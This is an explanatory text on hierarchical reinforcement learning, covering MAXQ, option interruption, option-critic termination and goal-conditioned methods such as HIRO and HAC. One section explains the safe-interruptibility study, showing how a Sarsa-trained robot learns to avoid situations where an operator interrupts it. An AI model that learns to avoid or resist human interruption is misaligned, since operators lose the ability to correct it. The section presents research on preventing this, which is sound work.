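A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may not be hierarchically optimal.

Dietterich shows the difference with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The Exit subtask ends at either door and treats both as equally good.

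Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. Exit sends it through the lower door because that is the quickest way out, and the whole trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Going through the upper door would take only 4 + 2 = 6 moves, so the robot has carried out Exit perfectly but taken a longer route overall.

The programmer could fix this by giving the doors pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6, to match the distance left to the goal, but would need to know those values in advance. Dean and Lin's method, which Dietterich discusses, starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, replaces the guesses with the values it finds, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly isn't always faster than solving it once without a hierarchy.

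Correcting the pseudo-rewards also has a drawback. If the goal moves, they may send the robot to the wrong door, and an Exit policy that always picks the right door must depend on the goal's location. The simple version can ignore the goal, so the robot can reuse it wherever the goal is. Klissarov and colleagues call this property modularity and compare it to using a function in a program without worrying about how it works. Dietterich accepts some loss of performance because state abstraction speeds up learning so much. The basic taxi task has no such loss, because Navigate and Get can each end in only one place.

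Badly chosen termination conditions can cause worse problems. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room counts as successful if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot will go back into the first room, run Exit again, and repeat this forever, succeeding at every subtask.

### Partial programs

Parr and Russell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, let the programmer specify more of the behaviour by writing partial programs called hierarchies of abstract machines. At each point, a machine takes an action, calls another machine, returns to its caller, or reaches a choice that the programmer has left open. The agent learns only what to do at these choices.

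Parr and Russell tested their hierarchy of machines in a maze with about 3,600 states and many obstacles. The top machine chose a direction at each intersection, the next level chose among four ways of dealing with obstacles, and the lowest level carried them out. The agent learned as much in 270,000 steps as a flat agent did in 9 million. As they acknowledge, much of that advantage came from the programmer, who had built knowledge of how to get around the maze into the machines.

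Their agent converges to a hierarchically optimal policy because it learns the value of each choice for the whole task. It therefore can't generally ignore the parts of the state that matter only outside the current machine.

Machines can also keep track of their own progress. One machine in the maze backs up one step and then attempts five steps sideways, whether or not the moves succeed. A MAXQ subtask can't count steps, so it has to end when something changes in the world. When Dietterich rebuilt this behaviour in MAXQ, the subtask ended once the agent had moved at least one square back and three squares sideways, or hit a wall. To measure this, the agent had to store the subtask's starting square as a parameter.

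The maze offered almost no opportunities for state abstraction, and MAXQ needed 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for a flat agent and about 4,300 for Parr's method. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster than the flat agent. The two agents explored differently, so the hierarchy may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that restricting an agent's choices can speed up learning even when it saves no memory.

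### The stack as a record of reasons

A MAXQ agent keeps its active subtasks in a stack, a list in which the most recent call is last. The agent adds a subtask's name and any parameters when it calls the subtask, and removes them when the subtask ends. If a parent subtask ends early, the agent also removes everything the parent called.

In the worked example, the stack is Root, Get, Navigate(R). Read from last to first, it shows that the taxi is going north to reach R, so that it can collect the passenger and then make the delivery. A single active option would show only that the taxi was heading for R. If the passenger were already on board and wanted to get out at R, the stack would be Root, Put, Navigate(R). The taxi would drive the same way but drop the passenger off on arrival.

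If an interruption erases the stack, a well-trained taxi can usually rebuild it from what it observes, because its progress is stored in the world, as in the key task. When the passenger is waiting at R, Root has to call Get, because Put can run only with the passenger on board. Get then calls Navigate(R), unless the taxi is already there. If the passenger is in the taxi, Root calls Put.

Rebuilding the stack can even help the taxi. If it loses its stack just after the passenger changes the destination, it will drive straight to the new destination. Dietterich's agent gained the same advantage without interruption by choosing again from the top of the hierarchy at every step, and it then reached optimal performance.

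If the agent loses its stack halfway through a journey, it has to choose again in a state where it wouldn't normally have to, and it needs good values there to choose well. Put usually makes its choices where the passenger gets in and at the destination, so the agent learns little about the value of Putdown anywhere else. Dietterich warns that an agent trained only this way will perform badly if it suddenly starts choosing again at every step.

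The agent can't rebuild information about the past, such as an option's step count, if the current state doesn't show it. Suppose the maze agent has to move three squares sideways and loses its record of the starting square after two. If it restarts the subtask from there, it will move three more squares, making five in total.

The taxi can recover its destination only because the destination is part of the state. If the passenger named it just once, when getting in, and Put passed it directly to Navigate, the stack would hold the only copy. After losing the stack, the taxi would still have a passenger to deliver but no record of the destination.

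## When to abandon a subgoal before it is finished

Dietterich's taxi responded promptly to a new destination when it chose again from the top of the hierarchy at every step. With reconsideration, which is less drastic, the agent keeps its current option unless switching would be better.

### Comparing the value of continuing with the value of switching

Sutton and colleagues proposed a rule for dropping options and proved that it is safe. Suppose the agent has a fixed set of options and a high-level policy $\mu$. It also knows $Q^\mu(s,o)$, the return it can expect in state $s$ if it runs option $o$ to its end and then follows $\mu$. If it drops $o$ and lets $\mu$ choose again, it can expect

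$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{q} \mu(q \mid s)\, Q^\mu(s,q)$$

where the sum is over the options available in $s$. The agent drops $o$ whenever $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$.

According to the interruption theorem, dropping options under this rule never lowers the expected return from any state, and it raises the return from every state where the agent has some chance of later dropping one. The theorem also covers semi-Markov options if the value of continuing takes into account what has happened since the option began. The agent doesn't have to switch at every opportunity, so it can apply the rule only where it knows the values.

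To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent applies the rule only during its first option and commits fully to every option after that. If it never reaches a state where switching looks better, its behaviour doesn't change. If it does reach one, it gives up $Q^\mu(s,o)$ and gets $V^\mu(s)$, which is larger. So if $\tilde{o}$ is option $o$ with the early exit added,

$$\sum_{o} \mu(o \mid s)\left[ r_s^{\tilde{o}} + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^{\tilde{o}}\, V^\mu(s') \right] \geq V^\mu(s)$$

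The term $V^\mu(s')$ on the left is the return from full commitment after the first option. By the same argument, the agent does at least as well if it also applies the rule during its second option, its third, and so on. In the limit, it applies the rule during every option.

The rule requires very little extra computation, because an agent that has planned with its options already has their values and only has to compare two numbers at each step. Sutton and colleagues call the result a "nearly free improvement".

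The benefit of abandoning an option early depends on accurate value estimates. An agent with poor estimates may drop a good option for a bad one, or switch back and forth between two options and finish neither. The untrained agent that wandered back and forth in the corridor is an extreme case.

### Landmarks and a moving mass

Sutton and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that had to cross a two-dimensional space as quickly as possible. Each primitive action moved it 0.01 units in any direction. It also had seven options, each leading in a straight line to a landmark, and it could start an option only within a certain distance of the option's landmark. One of the landmarks was at the goal.

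The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. With reconsideration, the agent turned towards the next landmark as soon as that became worthwhile, cutting corners and finishing in 474 steps. The best route using primitive actions took 425. Reconsideration removed 126 of the 175 extra steps without new planning or learning.

It didn't remove all of them because the values it compares are calculated as if the agent will commit to every option it chooses later. These values therefore underestimate what an agent can achieve if it is free to reconsider again.

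In a second task, the agent had to push a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option moved the mass to position 1 and stopped it there. The other moved it to position 2, but the agent could start this option only once the mass was past 0.5. With full commitment, the agent brought the mass almost to a standstill at position 1, then had to accelerate again, and took over 200 steps in total. With reconsideration, it switched options while the mass was still moving and took 121 steps.

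The first option ended when the agent stopped at position 1. A committed agent had to meet that condition to within 0.0001 in both position and speed before it could go on, even though stopping there had no value for the task.

An agent can take the rule to its limit by picking the highest-valued option at every step. It then follows an option for more than one step only if it happens to choose the same one again. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options are still useful to such an agent, because planning with them may have let it find good values much sooner.

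### Why learned options shrink to a single step

In these experiments, the designers supplied the options. Bacon and colleagues, whose option-critic agents learn their own options, give each termination condition $\beta_o$ adjustable parameters $\vartheta$ and change these in the direction that increases the expected return $J$. The termination gradient gives that direction:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

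The weight $d(s',o)$ reflects how often the agent arrives in $s'$ while option $o$ is running, with later visits counting for less. $A(s',o)$ is the advantage of continuing with $o$ over choosing again. The update makes the option more likely to end in $s'$ if this advantage is negative and more likely to continue if it is positive. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains the gradient in the same way.

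This is a soft form of the interruption rule, as Bacon and colleagues note. Both depend on whether $Q$ is smaller than $V$. Under the interruption rule, the agent drops the option at once, which amounts to setting $\beta_o(s')$ to 1, whereas a gradient update only moves $\beta_o(s')$ slightly toward 1. For example, if the agent computes the termination probability with a sigmoid function, as Bacon and colleagues' agents did, and the probability is 0.5, the advantage is −0.1 and the step size is 0.25, one update raises the probability to about 0.502.

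Over many updates, however, the options tend to shrink. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, $V(s')$ equals the highest option value in $s'$, so the best option has an advantage of zero and all the others have negative advantages. Updates can therefore only shorten options. Suppose two options are worth 0.60 and 0.61 in some state. Whenever the agent arrives there with the 0.60 option running, the update shortens that option, even though switching gains only 0.01. If the estimates later swap order, the updates shorten the other option too.

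Some random exploration in the high-level policy brings $V$ slightly below the maximum option value, which slightly favors continuing the best option. But the return doesn't reward options for lasting longer. *Learning Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options are never needed to achieve the best return, so options trained only to increase the return tend to disappear in the long run.

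If every option ends after one step, the agent still has a high-level policy and a list of options, but it has lost the stored subgoal that made it different from a flat agent, because its active option no longer affects what it does next.

If options shrink during learning, the agent loses the benefits of long options before it has learned much from them. It no longer makes long exploratory trips, and its high-level policy has to make as many decisions as a flat agent's. This problem doesn't arise in the interruption theorem, where the agent already has its options and their values before it considers interrupting an option.

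In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to every advantage so that an option within 0.01 of the best would tend to continue. With eight options per game, their agent outscored the original deep Q-network, a flat agent, on three of four games.

Another approach, proposed in *The Termination Critic* (2019), is to train the termination condition and the policy on different objectives. The designer might, for example, want options to end at bottlenecks such as doorways. The more likely an option is to reach the desired ending from its current state, the more the method lowers the probability of ending before then. The option can therefore continue even at steps where an alternative is better.

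### Making the agent pay to switch

Bacon and colleagues added their margin of 0.01 to fix a practical problem. Harb, Bacon and colleagues justified it in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), arguing that choosing an option takes computation, while following one already chosen takes little. They therefore penalize the agent by a deliberation cost $\eta$ whenever an option ends and it has to choose again. They note that some models of the brain's prefrontal areas make a similar distinction between slow planning over options and fast habits within them.

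With this cost, the termination gradient uses $A(s',o) + \eta$ in place of $A(s',o)$, so the update favors ending an option only when switching would gain more than $\eta$. Suppose the current option is worth 0.60 and $\eta$ is 0.02. If the best alternative is worth 0.61, the adjusted advantage is −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01, and the update makes the option more likely to continue. If the alternative is worth 0.65, the adjusted advantage is −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03, and the option becomes more likely to end.

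Longer options spread the penalty $\eta$ over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each step, its average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the average is 0.02 for a one-step option and about 0.002 for an option with $\kappa = 0.9$.

The agent can count only the immediate penalty for a switch, or it can also predict the penalties for all later switches. Counting only the immediate penalty gives the same margin that Bacon and colleagues used. To include later penalties, the agent has to learn to predict them as well as learn the values for the task.

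Harb and colleagues looked closely at Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a grid, trying to cover as much ground as possible and avoid enemies. Without a deliberation cost, the termination probability quickly rose to 100%. When they added the cost, the agent kept the same option for long stretches and ended it mainly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

The cost also improved scores, though not reliably. When the agent counted only immediate costs, a cost of 0.02 raised its score on all four games that Harb and colleagues tested, from 512 to 880 on Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero. But when it also counted future costs, a cost of 0.005 gave a score of 0 on Hero. A flat agent trained by a similar method had higher published scores on three of the four games, although its tests used different starting positions.

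The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards, because a margin of 0.02 means little in a game where options differ in value by 10. A designer must therefore choose the cost separately for each task. The options become shorter if it is too low, and the agent keeps following options it should drop if it is too high.

### Separating the end of a subtask from the next decision

In option-critic, the same termination condition determines an option's purpose and when the high-level policy chooses again. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these roles should be separate. A subtask's termination condition should determine which rewards count towards the subtask and where it ends. A second function, which they call decision interruption, should determine when control returns to a higher level. An agent can then reconsider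 its choice at every step without changing its subtasks.

On this view, option-critic applies the termination gradient to the wrong function. Liu and Jing suggest using the gradient to learn when the agent should reconsider, without changing when the subtasks themselves end. If the gradient changes when subtasks end, those that almost never end become nearly as hard to learn as the whole task, and those that end at nearly every step no longer help the agent explore.

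Liu and Jing use a small gridworld to show how an agent can lose reward by committing to a subgoal. The agent has to follow a corridor around a rectangular obstacle, from a square near one corner to the goal at another. It loses 1 point per move, and the goal is 12 moves away by the left-hand route and 14 by the right. At every decision, the high-level policy can choose only between two subgoals, one five squares away in each direction.

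When the agent reaches the first corner on the left route, it has a 50% chance of moving two extra squares along that route. When it reaches the first corner on the right route, it has a 50% chance of moving all the way to the far end of that side, which is five moves from the goal.

Liu and Jing worked out the best high-level policy for an agent that commits to each subgoal, and the best one for an agent that chooses again at every step. They then calculated the expected return of each policy under both ways of acting:

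| High-level policy | Commits to each subgoal | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best for an agent that commits | −12 | −11 |
| Best for an agent that chooses again | −14 | −8 |

The policy for a committed agent goes left. Its first subgoal is one square past the corner, so if the agent is carried two squares forward, it has to go back one square to reach the subgoal, and the journey takes 12 moves either way. If the same agent can choose again at every step, it continues from wherever it lands. The journey then takes only 10 moves when the agent is carried forward, and 11 on average. Committing when it acts therefore lowers the agent's average return from −11 to −12.

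The difference between −11 and −8 comes from planning for a way of acting that the agent doesn't use. An agent that can choose again at every step should go right, where it reaches the first corner after one move. If the corner doesn't carry it forward, it steps away and back until it does. These repeated attempts add two moves on average, and the last part of the journey takes five, for an average total of eight.

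A committed agent does badly with this policy. Its first subgoal is halfway up the right-hand side, so if the corner carries it to the far end, it turns round and walks back. It takes 14 moves either way, two more than if it had gone left.

In the −8 solution, the high-level policy uses subgoals only to pick a direction, although the low-level policy still aims for whatever subgoal it receives. For example, when the agent has stepped away from the corner, it chooses a subgoal five squares back along the corridor because the first move toward that subgoal leads to the corner. It drops the subgoal after that move.

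Liu and Jing proved that for two-level hierarchies, the four returns always come in this order, although some may be equal. They credit Sutton and colleagues with identifying the loss from committing when the agent acts, but say the earlier work overlooked the loss from training for commitment.

### Reconsidering at every step, but not from the start

Even if choosing again at every step is best in a two-level hierarchy, an agent may do better to commit to its choices early in training. In Liu and Jing's four-rooms experiments, option-critic agents that chose again at every step from the start did worse than agents that started with commitment in both of the settings the paper highlights.

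When an agent abandons options early, it loses the benefit of long exploratory trips, and the options become harder to learn. Suppose the agent drops a hallway option after two steps and a different option takes it through the hallway. The agent gets no experience of the first option reaching its end, and the later moves come from another policy.

Liu and Jing therefore let the agent commit to an option while it gathers experience, but train its high-level policy to choose again at every step. After each move, they apply the intra-option update to the high-level values with $\beta(s')$ set to 1. The update then uses $\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$, as if the agent were about to choose again in $s'$, even if it continues with $o$. The options keep their own termination conditions and have a separate set of values.

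They also tried training the agent in two stages. For the first 500 episodes, the agent commits to its options and learns them in the usual way. It then stops changing the options and retrains its high-level policy, choosing an option again at every step.

The table shows the average number of steps to the goal after about 900 to 1,000 training episodes. Each move had a one-in-three chance of going to a random neighbouring square, which could still be the intended one.

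| Training and test | Four options | Eight options |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained and tested with commitment | 48.8 | 28.9 |
| Trained with commitment, then choosing again at every step | 41.8 | 23.4 |
| Trained in two stages, then choosing again at every step | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| Committed in training but with the new update, then choosing again at every step | 16.5 | 16.8 |

With four options, letting an already trained agent choose again before finishing its current option saved 7 steps, and training with the new update saved another 25. Across ten sets of trained policies, the standard deviation was 35.1 steps for ordinary agents and 1.8 for agents trained with the new update, so much of the improvement may come from avoiding some very poor policies. With eight options, the ordinary agents did better and the gap was much smaller.

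Liu and Jing tested twelve combinations of randomness and number of options. In all twelve, choosing again reduced the average number of steps for agents trained in the usual way, and the new update reduced it further. In the most disruptive version, where half of the moves sent the agent to a random square, agents that had four options and committed throughout averaged 168.4 steps. Choosing again reduced this to 158.2, and the new update reduced it to 109.8.

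The two-stage method usually did worse than the new update. Liu and Jing think this is because the agent learned its options under one high-level policy and then had to use them under another, which called them in different places and at different frequencies.

They also tested reconsideration on a simulated four-legged robot (an "ant") controlled by Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), in which a high-level policy sets goals for a low-level one. After training, they gave the robot a 10% chance, every ten steps, of jumping to a random place on the map. With the same trained policies, the robot reached its goal 49.1% of the time when it committed to each subgoal and 72.1% when it chose a new one at every step.

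In one run, a jump left the robot far from the subgoal it was committed to, and it stayed almost still for 13 steps. The low-level policy probably couldn't act effectively towards a subgoal that far away. When the robot could choose again, the high-level policy immediately gave it a subgoal within reach.

Without the random jumps, choosing again helped much less. Success rose from 91.7% to 94.0% on the same kind of ant task, from 69.1% to 71.3% on an ant version of four rooms, and from 73.1% to 76.3% on a task with a robot arm. Choosing again seems to matter most when events can make a subgoal obsolete before the agent reaches it.

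Choosing again before a subgoal is finished can also make an agent perform worse. Liu and Jing's guarantee holds only if the high-level policy is optimal for the way of acting it was trained for, and they warn that a policy that hasn't finished learning may perform worse.

Some systems give every subgoal a fixed number of steps. Their high-level policy learns the value of starting a subgoal but not of continuing one partway through, so it has no basis for choosing between continuing and stopping. Liu and Jing suggest storing the elapsed time with the subgoal and learning a value for each combination of the two.

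### Why deeper hierarchies need more caution

In a hierarchy with three or more levels, choosing again from the top at every step can be a mistake even for a fully trained agent. Liu and Jing prove that doing so is safe if the top task can directly choose anything that the tasks below it can choose. Two-level hierarchies don't need this condition, but many deeper ones fail to meet it. In the taxi hierarchy, for example, Root can call Get and Put but not Navigate or the individual moves.

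Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which choosing again from the top of the hierarchy lowers the value of the top task, because each task in between is optimized for its own reward. Dietterich's robot, whose goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one, can illustrate this if we add a third level, so that Exit calls a subtask for going to one of the doors.

Suppose Exit has already chosen the upper door when the robot slips and ends up three moves from the upper door and two from the lower one. If the robot keeps going to the upper door, it needs 3 + 2 = 5 more moves. If it chooses again from the top, Root has to call Exit, which now picks the lower door because it is closer, and the robot needs 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Choosing again adds three moves because Root can't select the upper door itself.

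If Root could call the door subtasks and the moves directly, it could choose the best route itself and lose nothing by reconsidering. But it would then have many more choices to learn about, which the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

The agent can instead go back to a conditional rule and drop its current subtasks only when choosing again is better according to the top task's own values. In the example, continuing takes five moves and choosing again takes eight, so the robot would continue. Liu and Jing prove a version of this rule for hierarchies of any depth. To use it, the robot must keep a record of which door it was heading for, and Root must have a value for continuing towards that door as well as one for calling Exit afresh.

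### Interruptions from outside during training

So far, the agent has decided for itself when to drop a subgoal. During training, a human operator may step in and override its actions, which could affect what it learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. The robot gets more reward for fetching, but it rains half the time, and then the operator has to bring the robot in. The operator wants to protect the robot from the rain without teaching it to avoid going out.

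Whether the robot learns to stay inside depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, while Sarsa, another standard method, uses the value of the action that actually comes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s',A_{t+1}) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose sorting earns 0.6 and fetching a box earns 1, but the robot earns nothing if it comes back without a box. There is no discounting, and the operator makes the robot come back on half of its trips. With Sarsa, $A_{t+1}$ is "fetch" half the time and "come back" the other half, so the value of going out settles around 0.5, which is less than 0.6, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. With Q-learning, the best next action is always "fetch", so the value of going out is 1 and the robot keeps going out.

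Sarsa's estimate is accurate as long as the operator continues to step in. If half of all trips keep failing, the robot does earn more by sorting. The estimate is a problem if the interruptions are only a temporary part of training, or if the operator doesn't want them to influence the robot's choices.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite an operator's interruptions, it converges to the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property in finite environments, provided the agent still explores enough. Sarsa lacks the property but gains it with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

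The exploration condition matters because a robot stopped by the operator on every trip would never fetch a box and so couldn't learn the value of fetching one. Orseau and Armstrong allow interruptions to become more frequent during training, but slowly enough that the agent keeps gaining experience of its own choices.

Outside interruptions can distort what an agent learns about its options. Suppose an operator takes over while the agent is running a hallway option, drives it back across the room and then lets it choose again. If the agent treats all of this as one run of the option, SMDP Q-learning includes the operator's detour in its estimate of the option's value. Intra-option learning largely avoids this, because it ignores moves that the option's own policy wouldn't have made.

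## A high-level policy that sets goals for a low-level one

In the methods described so far, the high-level policy has mostly chosen from a fixed list, with a separate policy for each entry. Dietterich's Navigate subtask was a partial exception, because it could drive to any of four squares. A goal-conditioned policy extends this to any number of targets. The high-level policy outputs a description of a target situation, and a single low-level policy tries to bring it about.

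### Managers and workers

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) arranges Q-learning agents in a hierarchy, where each manager sets tasks for a sub-manager one level down. At first the commands mean nothing to the sub-manager, which learns by trial and error what earns reward under each one. In a maze, the system eventually explored more efficiently than a flat Q-learner.

The system depends on a rule that *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* calls reward hiding. A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, even if the command doesn't help with the manager's own task. Suppose a manager sends its sub-manager to the north-east corner of a maze when the exit is in the south-west. The sub-manager earns its full reward for reaching the corner, while the manager earns nothing and has to learn to give a different command. If the sub-manager also went unrewarded, it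 might learn not to go to the north-east corner when told to, and the manager would lose a skill it may need in another maze.

### Ten steps towards one goal

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to simulated robots in a system called HIRO. The robot is a four-legged ant like Liu and Jing's. In one task, Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block to where it obstructs the path, so the ant has to go around the block first and push it aside.

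Every $c$ steps, the high-level policy looks at the state $s_t$ and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a list of desired changes in the ant's position and the positions of its limbs. The low-level policy sees the state and the goal, and chooses how to move the joints. After each move, HIRO updates the goal so that it still refers to the same place:

$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

The low-level policy's reward is minus the distance that remains:

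$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Suppose that only the east-west position matters, and that the ant is at 0 with a goal 5 metres to the east. If the ant moves 1 metre east, the goal becomes 4 metres east and the reward is −4. After another metre, the goal is 3 metres east and the reward is −3. The low-level policy never receives the reward for the task itself, but these rewards give it useful feedback from its first step, long before the ant finds the target.

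The high-level policy learns only from the task's reward. It treats all $c$ steps, usually 10, as one action, much as SMDP Q-learning treats an option.

After up to 10 million steps of training, the best HIRO policies reached the end of a U-shaped maze 99% of the time and succeeded 92% of the time on Ant Push. On Ant Fall, where the ant must push a block into a chasm to cross it, they succeeded 66% of the time. A flat agent made almost no progress on these tasks.

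Nachum and colleagues also tried expressing goals in a learned representation, as a 2017 neural-network version of feudal learning does. This failed completely on all three tasks. They think the reason is that a learned representation is meaningless early in training, so the low-level policy gets no useful reward. The comparison may be unfair to the 2017 system, because its code wasn't public and they had to reconstruct its main features within their own system.

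### Repairing old records

HIRO stores its experience and learns from it many times, so it needs much less interaction with the environment. But the low-level policy keeps changing, so the same goal may lead to a different outcome a million steps later. The high-level policy's older data then shows the outcomes of goals given to an earlier version of the low-level policy.

Suppose an ant earns 1 point for reaching an apple 2.5 metres to the east and loses 1 point for reaching a bomb 5 metres to the east, and that $c = 3$. Early in training, the high-level policy sets a goal 6 metres to the east. The low-level policy still moves the ant only 1 metre per step, so after three steps the ant has collected the apple and is at 3 metres. The high-level policy's record of this is "goal +6, reward 1, ended at 3".

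Later, the low-level policy learns to cover half of the remaining distance at each step. The same goal now takes the ant to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25 metres, so it collects the apple but also hits the bomb, for a total reward of 0. If the high-level policy learns from the old record, it will overestimate the value of the goal.

HIRO repairs the record by changing the goal. It looks for the goal that would make the current low-level policy most likely to take the old actions. If exploration adds random noise of a fixed size to the actions, this is the goal that minimises

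$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \pi_{\text{low}}(s_i, g_i) \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is the action the ant took in state $s_i$, and $g_i$ is the candidate goal after the usual update for movement. In the example, the ant moved 1 metre from each of the positions 0, 1 and 2:

| Candidate goal | What the current policy would do at 0, 1 and 2 | Sum of squared differences from 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---:|
| +6 | 3, 2.5, 2 | 7.25 |
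| +4 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 1.25 |
| +3 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.25 |

The best match is +3, so the record becomes "goal +3, reward 1, ended at 3". If the high-level policy chose +3 now, the ant would get to about 2.6 metres, collect the apple and miss the bomb. The end position in the new record is still slightly wrong, but the reward is correct.

HIRO can't check every possible goal, so it compares ten: the original goal, the change in position the ant actually achieved, and eight random goals near that change. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks, but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the low-level policy first and then freezing it, so that old records stayed valid. This worked better than relabelling on a simple apple-gathering task, but worse on the harder tasks, where the ant needed to learn new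 movements as it reached new places.

### From HIRO to learning from recorded behaviour

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which Levy and colleagues published in its final form in 2019, repairs records in a simpler way. It replaces the high-level policy's goal with the state that the low-level policy reached, as if that state had been the goal all along. In the apple example, this also gives +3. HIRO and HAC can give different goals if the ant walks into a wall. If it pushes east as hard as it can but gets no further than 3 metres, its actions still fit a distant goal, so HIRO would probably keep a distant goal, while HAC would record +3.

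HAC's relabelled records never show a failure, so they could encourage the high-level policy to set goals that are too far away. HAC therefore sometimes tests a goal by letting the low-level policy pursue it without exploratory noise, and penalises the high-level policy if the attempt fails. In a U-shaped ant maze, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both kinds of relabelling sped up learning, and that HIRO's kind helped more.

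Director (Hafner et al., 2022) works from camera images. Raw images make poor goals because two nearly identical situations can differ in thousands of pixels, so Director learns a compact representation of images and a model of how actions change it. Every eight steps, the high-level policy chooses a goal in this representation. Both levels train on sequences that the model generates using the current low-level policy, which largely avoids the problem of outdated records.

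More recent agents often learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, which removes the moving target. SHARSA (Park et al., 2025) trains its high-level policy to predict where the recorded robot was 25 or 50 steps later on its way to a given goal. Its low-level policy learns to copy the actions that led there. As in HAC's relabelling, each subgoal during training is a state that the robot reached. When SHARSA acts, its high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals at every step and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The 25 or 50 steps therefore determine how far ahead the subgoal is, but not how long the agent keeps it.

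*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) uses subgoals only during training, to teach a flat policy how to reach distant goals, so the finished agent has no high-level policy.

### How far better exploration explains the results

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and several co-authors later investigated why HIRO worked, using four ant tasks, two of which involved pushing a block to a target. They first separated two roles of the number $c$, which is normally 10 and sets both how many steps the high-level policy treats as one action when it learns and how many steps it keeps a goal when it explores.

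Learning from single steps badly hurt performance on two tasks. Anything longer than one step was enough to avoid this, and going further had no clear benefit. Keeping goals for longer while exploring helped somewhat on three tasks. But even when HIRO chose a new goal at every step, it often made progress where flat agents made almost none, so keeping goals for longer couldn't fully explain its advantage.

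A more direct test used the flat "shadow" agent, which took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent and the rest from its own attempts. The best version added up rewards over three steps. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze.

The team then tried to produce good experience without a hierarchy, in two ways:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat agent on the task and another to reach randomly chosen goals. Every few steps, it picks which of them will act next, choosing the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time.
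- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat agents on the same task and picks one at random every few steps.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push. Neither method has a high-level policy that learns which goals to set, so learning to set goals seems to have contributed little to HIRO's performance on most of these tasks. Both methods usually did better when they kept the same agent in control for several steps than when they switched agents at every step.

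The hierarchical design does seem to help by using separate neural networks for reaching goals and for solving the task. HIRO did worse when its two levels were merged into a single network with separate outputs. Explore & Exploit also did worse with a merged network, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one network directing the other.

### Results that exploration can't explain

Park and colleagues trained their offline agents on recordings of a scripted robot that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked through a maze at random, independently of the test goals. In the tests, the agents had to arrange eight cubes, solve button puzzles in which pressing one button also changes its neighbours, or reach distant locations in the maze. Each task had five test goals.

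The table shows success rates in percent. The first three rows use a billion recorded steps and the last row uses 100 million. "Long updates" means the agent learned values from rewards added up over 25 or 50 steps. The last column shows a version of SHARSA that also learns values for its low-level actions.

| Task | Flat, one-step updates | Flat, long updates | Two levels, imitation only | Two levels, long updates |
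|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 16 | 71 | 5 | 98 |
| 24-button puzzle | 16 | 36 | 4 | 72 |
| Humanoid in a maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 68 |

The 2019 paper concluded that hierarchy made training easier only by adding up rewards over several steps. The results on the cubes are evidence against that, because the flat agent never succeeded there even though its updates also added up rewards over many steps.

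The clearest comparison is between two agents that only imitated the recorded behaviour. The flat agent scored 0% on the cubes and the two-level agent 27%. Neither explored or learned a value function, so the difference must come from splitting the policy. Park and colleagues argue that the right action for a distant goal is hard to learn because it depends on the layout of the whole environment, while choosing a nearby subgoal and acting to reach it are both simpler.

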